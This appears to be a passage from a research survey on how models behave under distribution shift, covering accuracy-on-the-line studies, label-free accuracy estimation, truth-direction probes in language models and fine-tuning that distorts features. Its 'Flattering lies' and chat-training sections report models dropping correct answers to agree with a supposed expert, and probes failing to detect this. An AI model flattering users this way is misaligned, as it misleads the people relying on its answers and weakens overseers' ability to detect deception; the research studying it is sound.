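Much of the distribution gap on ImageNet came from sampling error in how the new pictures were chosen. To make them about as easy as the old ones, Recht and colleagues had matched them by selection frequency, the share of online workers who accept a picture as an example of its label, which they estimated from about ten workers per picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that with so few workers, some pictures get in by luck. If 70% of people would accept a picture, at least nine out of ten workers will accept it about 15% of the time. The pool of candidate pictures probably contained more of these doubtful pictures than the original ImageNet did, so more of them ended up in the new test set.

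Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 workers. On average, 85.2% of workers matched an original picture to its label, compared with 80.7% for a new picture, although earlier estimates had put the new pictures slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias in those estimates, they could explain all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in score. Most of the drop therefore came from pictures that people also found harder to match to their labels, so it is little evidence about whether the networks had learned the wrong features.

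Harder pictures could also explain why the order of the networks stayed the same. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each network has a skill s and each picture has a difficulty. The difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. If the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

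The probit of an accuracy is the result of applying the inverse function, Φ⁻¹, to it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. In this model the probit is a linear function of skill on any test set, so if each network is plotted by its probits on two test sets, the points lie on a straight line. If v is 1 and the average difficulty rises by 0.5, every network's probit falls by 0.35, which lowers one network's accuracy from 97.7% to 95.0% and another's from 84.1% to 74.1%.

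The better network loses fewer percentage points here even though the shift affects both networks in the same way. The slopes above 1 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore weak evidence that better networks are more robust. They are also weaker evidence against overfitting than they appear, because harder pictures could have masked the effect of a modest amount of it.

Under the model, the same pictures are hard for every network. If one network does poorly on unusual backgrounds and another on unusual poses, a single skill score can't describe both, and a shift may change which one scores higher.

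### Which shifts produce a straight line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for straight lines across many more shifts, using over 3,000 trained models. They trained models of many kinds on the same distribution, tested each one before and after a shift, and plotted it as a point with its ordinary accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other. Both axes used the probit scale. The table shows R², the share of the variation in OOD scores that a straight line accounts for:

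| Training data | Test data after the shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs | New cameras, networks without pretraining | 0.536 |
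| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

Where the line fit the scores closely, changing a model's size, regularisation or length of training moved the model along the line but not off it. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 pictures had the same effect. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures, fell on the same line as neural networks.

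Two models can share a line without having learned the same features, as a nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network do despite working very differently. They can also give different answers, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their copies of ResNet-50.

A high R² is also partly due to the wide range of models. A line fitted to classifiers ranging from very weak to excellent can fit closely and still be little help in choosing between two networks that both score 95%.

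The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the WILDS task that tests models on tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with about 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Averaging each model's score over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed can't fully explain it. Strongly altering the training images at random reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

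### How noise can break the line

To explain both the lines and the exceptions, Miller and colleagues analysed a case with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution centred on μ or −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers +1 when θ·x is positive, and the probit of its accuracy is

θ·μ / (σ|θ|)

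The shift multiplies μ by α, multiplies σ by γ and moves the class centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The new probit is

(α/γ) · (old probit) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / |θ|)

With many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the second term is close to zero. Every classifier then lies near a line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy before the shift has 91.9% after it, and one with 84.1% has 75.8%.

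The second term may not be small if the shift is related to the classifier. An adversary who knows θ can choose the Δ that lowers the score most. A network may also have learned about Δ from its pretraining data and do better than the line predicts.

The linear relationship between ordinary and shifted test scores can also break down if the shift changes how much the inputs vary in some directions relative to others. Suppose one classifier uses a feature that averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second uses a feature that averages 2/3 and −2/3, with a standard deviation of 1/3. Both are right 97.7% of the time. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 92.1% and the second's to 73.6%, because the noise is larger relative to the second feature's standard deviation. If the noise instead had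 the same standard deviation as the feature it was added to, both would fall to 92.1%.

Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the ordinary random noise with noise that varied in the same directions as the pictures. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The Bayesian networks described earlier likewise did worst when the noise was in directions in which the training digits hardly varied. The ordinary test set doesn't vary much in those directions either, so it can't measure how a network will respond to changes along them.

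### Changing the training data moves the line

Models that fall on the same line were usually trained on the same distribution. Miller and colleagues also tested networks with other training data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images stayed on the original lines, with higher scores on both tests. On the camera-trap photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line.

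One study used ImageNet networks to classify CIFAR-10 pictures without any fine-tuning. These networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original distribution, and part from the new pictures being harder for networks, although people do about equally well on both sets.

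Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and compared losses instead of accuracies. For models trained on one dataset, the loss on test y follows from the loss on test x:

loss on y ≈ K · (loss on x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on that dataset can reach on each test, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size or the training algorithm's settings hardly moved this curve. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, moved it only slightly. Changing the pretraining text moved it substantially.

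This is good evidence that the training data matter more than the architecture for how scores on different tests relate. It supports a fixed rule relating those scores only among models trained on the same data. A predictable loss doesn't guarantee a useful ability. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

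Finding the line normally requires labelled examples from the new distribution, and someone who has enough of those can simply measure accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Run several networks on ordinary test examples and on unlabelled examples from the new distribution.
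2. For each pair of networks, calculate how often they give the same answer on each set.
3. Convert these rates to probits and fit a straight line to them.
4. Use the slope and intercept of that line to convert each network's ordinary accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

The estimate works when the agreement line nearly coincides with the accuracy line. For CIFAR-10 pictures with fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228. For a network with 95% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 88.3% and the accuracy line gives 87.4%. The average error was 2 percentage points or less on datasets where agreement followed a straight line.

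Users can also get a warning, without labels, that accuracy may not follow a line. On Camelyon17, where it did not, agreement did not follow one either. But it is not clear why the two lines should match. Baek and colleagues found that they matched only for neural networks, even on shifts where other kinds of model followed the same accuracy line as the networks.

### Spurious features bend the line

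Networks can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If most of them judge a bird by its background, they will agree that a gull in a forest is a landbird. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied this kind of shift by training 500 models on each of six datasets, including Waterbirds. In a typical case, 90% of the training examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, and the OOD test set contained equal numbers of both. Then:

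ordinary accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

A model might be right on 90% of the majority and 70% of the minority, which gives it an ordinary accuracy of 88% and an OOD accuracy of 80%. A second model that relies more on the background might be right on 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority. Its ordinary accuracy is higher, at 90.5%, but its OOD accuracy is lower, at 72.5%.

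Liang and colleagues found that such reversals can be systematic. On datasets with a spurious feature, the models' scores followed a curve instead of a line, even on the probit scale. Along part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. On datasets with a rare group but no spurious feature, the curve became straight on the probit scale.

They also tested the cause directly. The task was to tell birds and planes from horses and cars, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. They varied how strongly this feature correlated with the label but held constant the number of training pictures, the size of each class, and the numbers of animals and vehicles. The curve bent more as the correlation got stronger.

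The points still lay close to the curve, so the ordinary score was still informative about the OOD score. But assuming a straight line would tend to overestimate OOD accuracy, and the agreement method also overestimated it. With a spurious feature, agreement between models was higher than their accuracy, presumably because they relied on the same feature and misclassified the same pictures.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten methods of predicting OOD accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. They measured how well each method ranked the models. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predicted order is exactly right, 0 means that it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 means that it is exactly backwards. For the agreement method, the results included:

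| Test data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.991 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.473 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 0.162 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.530 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.637 |

In the last two cases, a hospital that used agreement to choose a model would have tended to choose a worse one. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on birds, faces and X-rays to spurious correlations, because the methods worked much better on single categories of another dataset without such correlations. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues is stronger evidence for the same explanation.

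### Does success on one shift carry over to another?

A model's score after a shift might depend on only its ordinary score and a general robustness that helps with every shift. If so, a model that did better on one OOD test than its ordinary score predicted would tend to do the same on others.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. The models had to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. They fine-tuned each model on at most 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, SNLI or MNLI (the MultiNLI collection described earlier). During fine-tuning, they repeatedly tested the model on that dataset and on seven others.

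To remove the effect of in-domain accuracy, they fitted a curve that predicted each OOD score from the in-domain score at the same point in training. If the curve predicted 70% and the model scored 74%, the remainder was +4 points. They then correlated the remainders for each pair of OOD tests.

Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and using larger models or a different training dataset did not make the results more consistent. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, since each model had only three training runs and removing the effect of the in-domain score leaves less variation to measure. But if robustness were general, the correlations should still have been mostly positive, and they were not.

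The scores themselves also varied widely from test to test. The table shows two models fine-tuned on SNLI, with chance at 50% throughout:

| Test | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The OPT model did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Its MNLI score therefore did not show that it had learned to compare the meanings of sentences. OLMo2 scored 20 points higher than the OPT model on PAWS but 16 points lower on SciTail, a set of science sentences, so one OOD test is not enough to rank the two models.

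These models are small and old by current standards, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models' pretraining text included some of the test sentences. The results also cover only one kind of task.

### Consistency in current models

Outside researchers usually don't know the training distribution of the strongest current models, so they can't easily say which inputs are OOD. In a related study, *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

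The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. The measure is severe. If a model is right on five of its six tries at one question, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

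5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3

so a single slip cuts the model's score for that family from 1 to 1/3. If each answer were an independent 97% chance, though, the probability of 16 correct answers would be only about 61%. The real models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions.

This test mainly measures consistency. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The input was identical each time, so a shift can't explain the difference. The other half came from questions that a model always got wrong, but these weren't especially likely to be variants. The original was the most-failed question in about a quarter of the families with failures, as expected by chance if all four questions in a family were equally hard. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed,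 so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

One kind of error does look like an effect of the training distribution. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail, for example by giving the standard solution to a well-known riddle after someone had altered its key condition.

Requiring consistency widened the differences between models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when consistency was required. The order of the 18 models hardly changed, with only a few swaps between neighbours. The similar order is weaker evidence for a fixed rule than it may seem, because both scores come from the same answers to the same questions.

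### What would settle the question

A decisive test would compare networks with the same ordinary score. Researchers could train many networks on one dataset with different seeds and architectures, and others on different mixtures of the same kinds of example. Before measuring each OOD score, they would predict it from the line or curve fitted to earlier models. The shifts should be a fair sample of those that occur in use, since collections such as WILDS over-represent shifts that cause large drops. Some tests should use inputs on which two plausible rules give different answers.

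Each network would then need to be tested on two separate sets of examples from every shifted distribution. A network that beats its prediction on the first set only by luck should not consistently beat it on the second. If the same networks keep doing better or worse than predicted, they have learned something that the ordinary test did not measure. Large, repeatable differences between seeds would support the view that training does not determine behaviour on new inputs. Differences mainly between training mixtures would support the view that the mixture determines which rule a network learns. If networks hardly differed, even on the tests that distinguish two rules, a shift would seem to lower scores without exposing different solutions.

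The researchers can't tell from test scores alone whether such differences lie in the features or in the readout. They would also have to retrain the last layer of the networks that did worse than predicted and see which ones caught up.

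## Do internal signals in language models keep their meaning on new inputs?

Fitting a new last layer can show whether an image network that fails after a shift still has the features it needs. Researchers have asked a similar question about language models, often about one signal, a direction in the representation that separates true statements from false ones. If this signal kept its meaning on new inputs, it could reveal when a model was stating something that its activations mark as false.

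To find a truth direction, researchers train a linear probe on labelled true and false statements, often using the last token's representation h. They take the probe's weights w as the direction and score each statement by w·h. They usually measure the probe's success by its AUROC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

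When a probe fails on new inputs, the model may no longer represent truth in a form that a probe can detect, or the probe may have learned a direction that only coincided with truth in its training statements.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC on the negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. The probes may have detected whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain sentence true but a negated one false. Reversing the sign of every score would have made them almost perfect, so these layers still contained the information needed to separate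 true negated sentences from false ones. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences worked on both kinds.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, argue that the representations themselves are fragile. They reworded true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order ("In France, the city of Paris is"), negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then measured how unfamiliar each version was to the model by its perplexity:

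perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token given the earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. If rewording lowers those probabilities to 1/20, the perplexity rises to 20. As a check, Haller and colleagues used a model whose training text is public. Word sequences from versions with higher perplexity tended to appear less often in that text, with a correlation of −0.69.

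For each version, the researchers trained a new probe on some of the reworded statements and tested it on the rest, so a low score can't be due to the probe having seen only the original wording. They then plotted AUROC against average perplexity and fitted a straight line. A steeper downward slope means that probes lose more of their ability to tell true statements from false ones as the wording becomes less familiar.

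On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and the slope was about −0.45 for both linear and non-linear probes. A third method, which asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers, had a slope of −0.64. These are some of the slopes for non-linear probes:

| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | MMLU (exam questions) |
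|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but some are larger than 1 in size, so they are not correlations. They are better for comparing conditions than for judging how much a particular typo lowers accuracy. Comparing models also needs care, because if typos raise perplexity less in a large model than in a small one, the large model may have a steeper slope even when AUROC falls by the same amount in both.

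The Gemma models are an exception, since most of their slopes are close to zero. Their representations may be robust, or the probes may have had little accuracy to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its AUROC was only 0.59 before any rewording, which left little room for a drop.

The representation degraded even when the model knew the answer. On exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the slope was −0.67, compared with −0.53 for all the questions. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the degradation, because translation lowered AUROC without measurably raising perplexity.

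The results also don't show that the signal was lost from the whole model. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the reworded ones, so truth may have been easier to read from a different layer. Some rewordings may also have removed information, since a typo in the name of a little-known city can make the city impossible to identify. Negation hardly affected the new probes, although earlier researchers had found that probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. Haller and colleagues attribute those earlier failures to the trained probes rather than the representations.

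### Different tasks, different directions

Comparisons between tasks also provide evidence that internal signals are fragile. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred well between some sets of general-knowledge questions, but performance dropped sharply for most other combinations. The cosine similarity between the weights of probes trained on different sets was mostly below 0.5.

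These probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is a different task from judging whether a given statement is true. A probe can do this partly by detecting questions the model tends to get wrong, and the signs of such questions may well differ between biology and arithmetic. Finding that the directions for correctness differ between subjects is therefore only indirect evidence that the directions for truth do too.

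Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on six of the tasks and tested it on the seventh. Both this probe and the best weighted sum of the six separate probes did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task. But a single probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly less accurate than the seven specialised ones. One direction can therefore work fairly well on all seven tasks, although the researchers couldn't find it without examples from each.

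### Flattering lies

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make the case that truth signals survive. They used five kinds of statement:

- true by definition ("A triangle has three sides")
- true as a matter of fact ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- true by logic
- true within a work of fiction
- true as a moral judgement

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four.

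The same probes almost entirely failed on flattering lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model abandoned its first answer and agreed with the expert, they counted this as a lie. For comparison, they asked the same question with the same expert favouring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't identify the lies by detecting agreement alone.

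An expert's opinion is a reason to change one's mind, so the message may have persuaded the model. If it did, the new answer wasn't a lie, and a truth probe should not flag it. The model did change its answer more often when it had been less confident. Still, a probe trained on these examples could separate the two cases with an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations differed in some way between them.

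In another test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the request and counted as a lie. Probes trained in this setting had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. They seem to have learned something closer to whether a statement followed the user's request.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them, including the flattering lies. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain often fails to find it.

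Such a probe can also succeed by combining separate signals from each domain, even if the model has no signal common to them. Suppose that a representation has two numbers. In one domain, the first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while the second is always 0. In another domain, the second number tracks truth in this way and the first is always 0. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives every statement in the second domain a score of 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect in both domains, but it would fail in a third domain with its own separate signal. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, which fits this explanation.

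Ying and colleagues looked for more general directions by removing the first one from every representation and training a new probe on what was left. After four removals, they had five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked in all the domains. They then removed the general directions and those shared by only some domains, and trained probes on single domains. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere, so the model has both general and domain-specific directions. But a domain may have several signals of its own, so each of the five general directions could still be a sum of specific ones. Ying and colleagues also raise this possibility.

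### Measuring similarity where the data vary

Ying and colleagues object to using ordinary cosine similarity to compare probes. Their representations have 8,192 numbers but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Weights along the other directions hardly affect any score, so training barely constrains them, much like the weights attached to the black corner pixels in the digit experiments. Two probes can therefore point in very different directions and still rank the statements in almost the same order.

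Their alternative, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, gives more importance to directions along which the test data vary more:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test representations. If the data varied equally in every direction, this would be the ordinary cosine between a and b.

Take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that they are almost opposites. Now suppose that the test data have a variance of 1 along the first direction, a variance of 0.01 along the second, and no covariance between them. The new similarity is

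(1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83

so the two probes largely agree on these data.

Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe trained on one would do on the other with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This result weakens one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments, because low ordinary cosine similarity doesn't show that two probes use different signals. The result doesn't affect their finding that most probes failed to transfer.

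The 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If one probe was trained on the test domain and ranks its statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores closely follow the first probe's must rank them well too. The measure also requires labelled examples from the new domain to train a probe there. It is useful for explaining why a probe transferred, but without those labels it can't be used to predict whether one will.

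### What chat training changed

Models represented flattering lies more like other falsehoods before they were trained to chat. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to answer users, a stage called chat training. Ying and colleagues compared models from before and after chat training, using probes trained on all the kinds of truth except moral judgements. The AUROC on flattering lies fell from 0.74 to 0.59 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.74 to 0.62 for the one with 70 billion. The probes' directions also became less similar.

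This compares two sets of weights, so it shows an effect of further training and not of new inputs on a finished network. It also means a probe tested on one version of a model may not work on the next.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than their predecessors do. But the same training could equally have produced the two changes separately. An AUROC of 0.74 was already weak, and in the Qwen models the drop appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on the method used to find the direction.

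### Readable signals and used signals

To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and observed its answers. They used 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

ln P(correct answer) − ln P(wrong answer)

with and without the added direction. Most directions specific to one domain made the difference larger, by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%. It raised the probability of both answers, but raised the wrong one more.

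So the general direction is good for detecting truth from the activations but poor for making answers more truthful. If it is only a sum of specific directions, the model may use some of those directions without using their sum.

However, the test favoured the specific directions. All the questions were about facts. Many of the specific directions came from sets of factual statements, while the general one also had to cover flattering lies. The direction specific to flattering lies did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also call the effects modest, because the model's confidence changed but its preferred answer did not reliably change.

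### Style, specialty and source

Studies of transfer often change several things at once, such as the topic, the writing style and how the wrong answers were made up. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these in medicine. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one in the style of a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and a casual online message. They trained probes on the textbook style in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on new textbook-style questions was 0.775.

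| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style, using the best layer for each style | 0.095 |
| Writing style, using the layer that was best for textbook questions | 0.16 |
| Source: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the truth direction as largely robust to style, based on the fall of 0.095. But for changes of source, they used only the layer that was best for textbook questions. Under the same rule, the fall for style was 0.16, larger than for MMLU. The AUROC before the fall was also only 0.775, or 0.275 above chance, so even a fall of 0.095 removes about a third of that margin. The result for specialty is more convincing, because the probe's performance fell very little on branches of medicine absent from its training data.

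Clinical notes were the hardest style. Their average perplexity was 62, compared with 8.6 for the textbook style, and AUROC fell by 0.144. Casual messages had a perplexity of 52, but AUROC fell by only 0.079. Unfamiliar wording therefore lowered AUROC, though by less than one might expect from Haller and colleagues' results.

Part of this fall came from the probe rather than the model. Mishra and colleagues also tried a simpler probe, whose direction is the average representation of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. With the same training examples and layer, its AUROC on clinical notes was 0.07 higher. Training on a mixture of all four styles also recovered an average of 0.06 on the three other styles.

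The large fall on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting its questions in the style of MedQA while keeping the answers word for word barely changed the AUROC, which was 0.559 compared with 0.561 for the originals. When Claude rewrote the answers too, the AUROC rose to 0.727. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam's writers wrote the wrong answers. The original questions seem to contain some readable signal, because a probe trained on them reached 0.670 on MMLU questions.

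AUROC can also miss a change in meaning, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In Llama 3 8B, the best cut-off between correct and incorrect was 0.64 for the textbook style, 0.97 for patients' questions and 0.04 for casual messages. A score of 0.5 would therefore count as correct in a casual message and incorrect in a patient's question. Someone who fixed the cut-off using textbook questions would make many more errors than the AUROC suggests.

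### How to tell a lost signal from a badly found one

A decisive experiment would begin by checking that the model knows the facts being tested. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a probe with only two labels must classify every statement as true or false, including statements about invented places that no model could know. They found that models have a third signal for statements that are neither. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model is unsure or that the probe is weak. Researchers could first ask the model about each fact in plain wording, and include some invented facts to see how the probe scores them.

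Researchers would then express the same facts in the old and the new form, and compare the old probe with a new one trained on the new form. They would need to test both probes at every layer on facts neither had seen, and use enough training examples that adding more no longer helped. In Poulis and colleagues' results, retraining the probe recovered the signal in some cases but not others. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the first probe had missed a signal that was there. On sums with three operations, under one of their prompts, even a probe trained on those sums reached only 0.59. A linear probe can miss a signal, so the next step would be to try non-linear probes and other layers.

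If the new probe succeeds, the old direction may have been a poor estimate of a general one, or the model may use a separate direction for the new inputs. Researchers could test this by training a probe on many other domains and none of the new inputs. If this probe worked on the new inputs, it would show that the model already had a shared direction. Ying and colleagues' all-domain probe can't show this because its training data included every domain in the test. A failure would be less conclusive, since training on a still wider range of domains might have worked.

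Finally, researchers could take a true and a false version of the same statement in the new form, swap the two activations along the direction they had found, and ask the model which version is correct. If its answers reversed, the model would still be using the signal on the new inputs. If they stayed the same, the probe might be reading information that the model doesn't use to answer.

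## Does narrow fine-tuning create new structure or use what is there?

Developers often fine-tune a network, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A few thousand examples can change its answers to questions that have nothing to do with them. It is tempting to conclude that the network now contains something new, but a large change in behaviour doesn't require a large change in what the network contains. In the simple readout described earlier, swapping two multipliers changed the answer for a gull in a forest without changing the representation. Fine-tuning could do something similar on a larger scale. (The effect of chat training on truth signals doesn't settle this, because it shows that the representations changed but not that they gained anything new.)

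### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Researchers commonly adapt a pretrained image network to a new task by replacing its readout, then training either every layer or only the new readout. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that training every layer usually gives better in-distribution accuracy but can give worse out-of-distribution accuracy.

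A two-layer linear network shows why. Suppose the pretrained layer computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the readout multiplies it by v. The right answer is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the network only needs v = 1. In the fine-tuning examples, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

If we train only the readout, v goes to 1 and the network is right for every input. If we train both layers, gradient descent changes the weights as follows, where ∝ means "in proportion to":

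change in v ∝ (1 − v·b₁) · b₁

change in b₁ ∝ (1 − v·b₁) · v

change in b₂ = 0

Like w₂ in the earlier two-input network, b₂ stays the same because its input is always 0. When the steps are very small, the first two rules keep v² − b₁² constant. If the new readout starts at v = 0, this quantity is −1, and training stops when v·b₁ = 1, at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The network then fits the fine-tuning examples perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.79 instead of the correct 1. If the readout starts at v = 2, the output for (0, 1) is 1.82 after training.

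A new readout can't fully repair this, because the feature is now 1.27x₁ + x₂, and no multiple of that equals x₁ + x₂. Stopping early doesn't help either, since v rises from 0 to 0.79 without reaching 1. But if we train the readout first, v is already 1 and the error is already zero when we start training both layers, so neither layer changes.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks, then tested the remedy on real ones. In-distribution figures are averages over six datasets, and OOD figures are averages over ten:

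| What they trained | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, from a random readout | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| The readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| The readout first, then every layer | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the readout gave better accuracy than training every layer on eight of the ten OOD tests. The two exceptions were the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, where the shift is mild. Even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to decide when to stop, training every layer, starting from a random readout, reached only 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for training the readout alone.

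Measurements of the representations support the explanation less strongly. On a dataset of animal photographs, training every layer moved the representations of in-distribution pictures by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD pictures by 0.0167. The OOD representations moved less, as the theory predicts, but only slightly less, whereas in the linear example the feature for an input such as (0, 1) doesn't move at all. Training the readout first reduced both distances to about 0.001.

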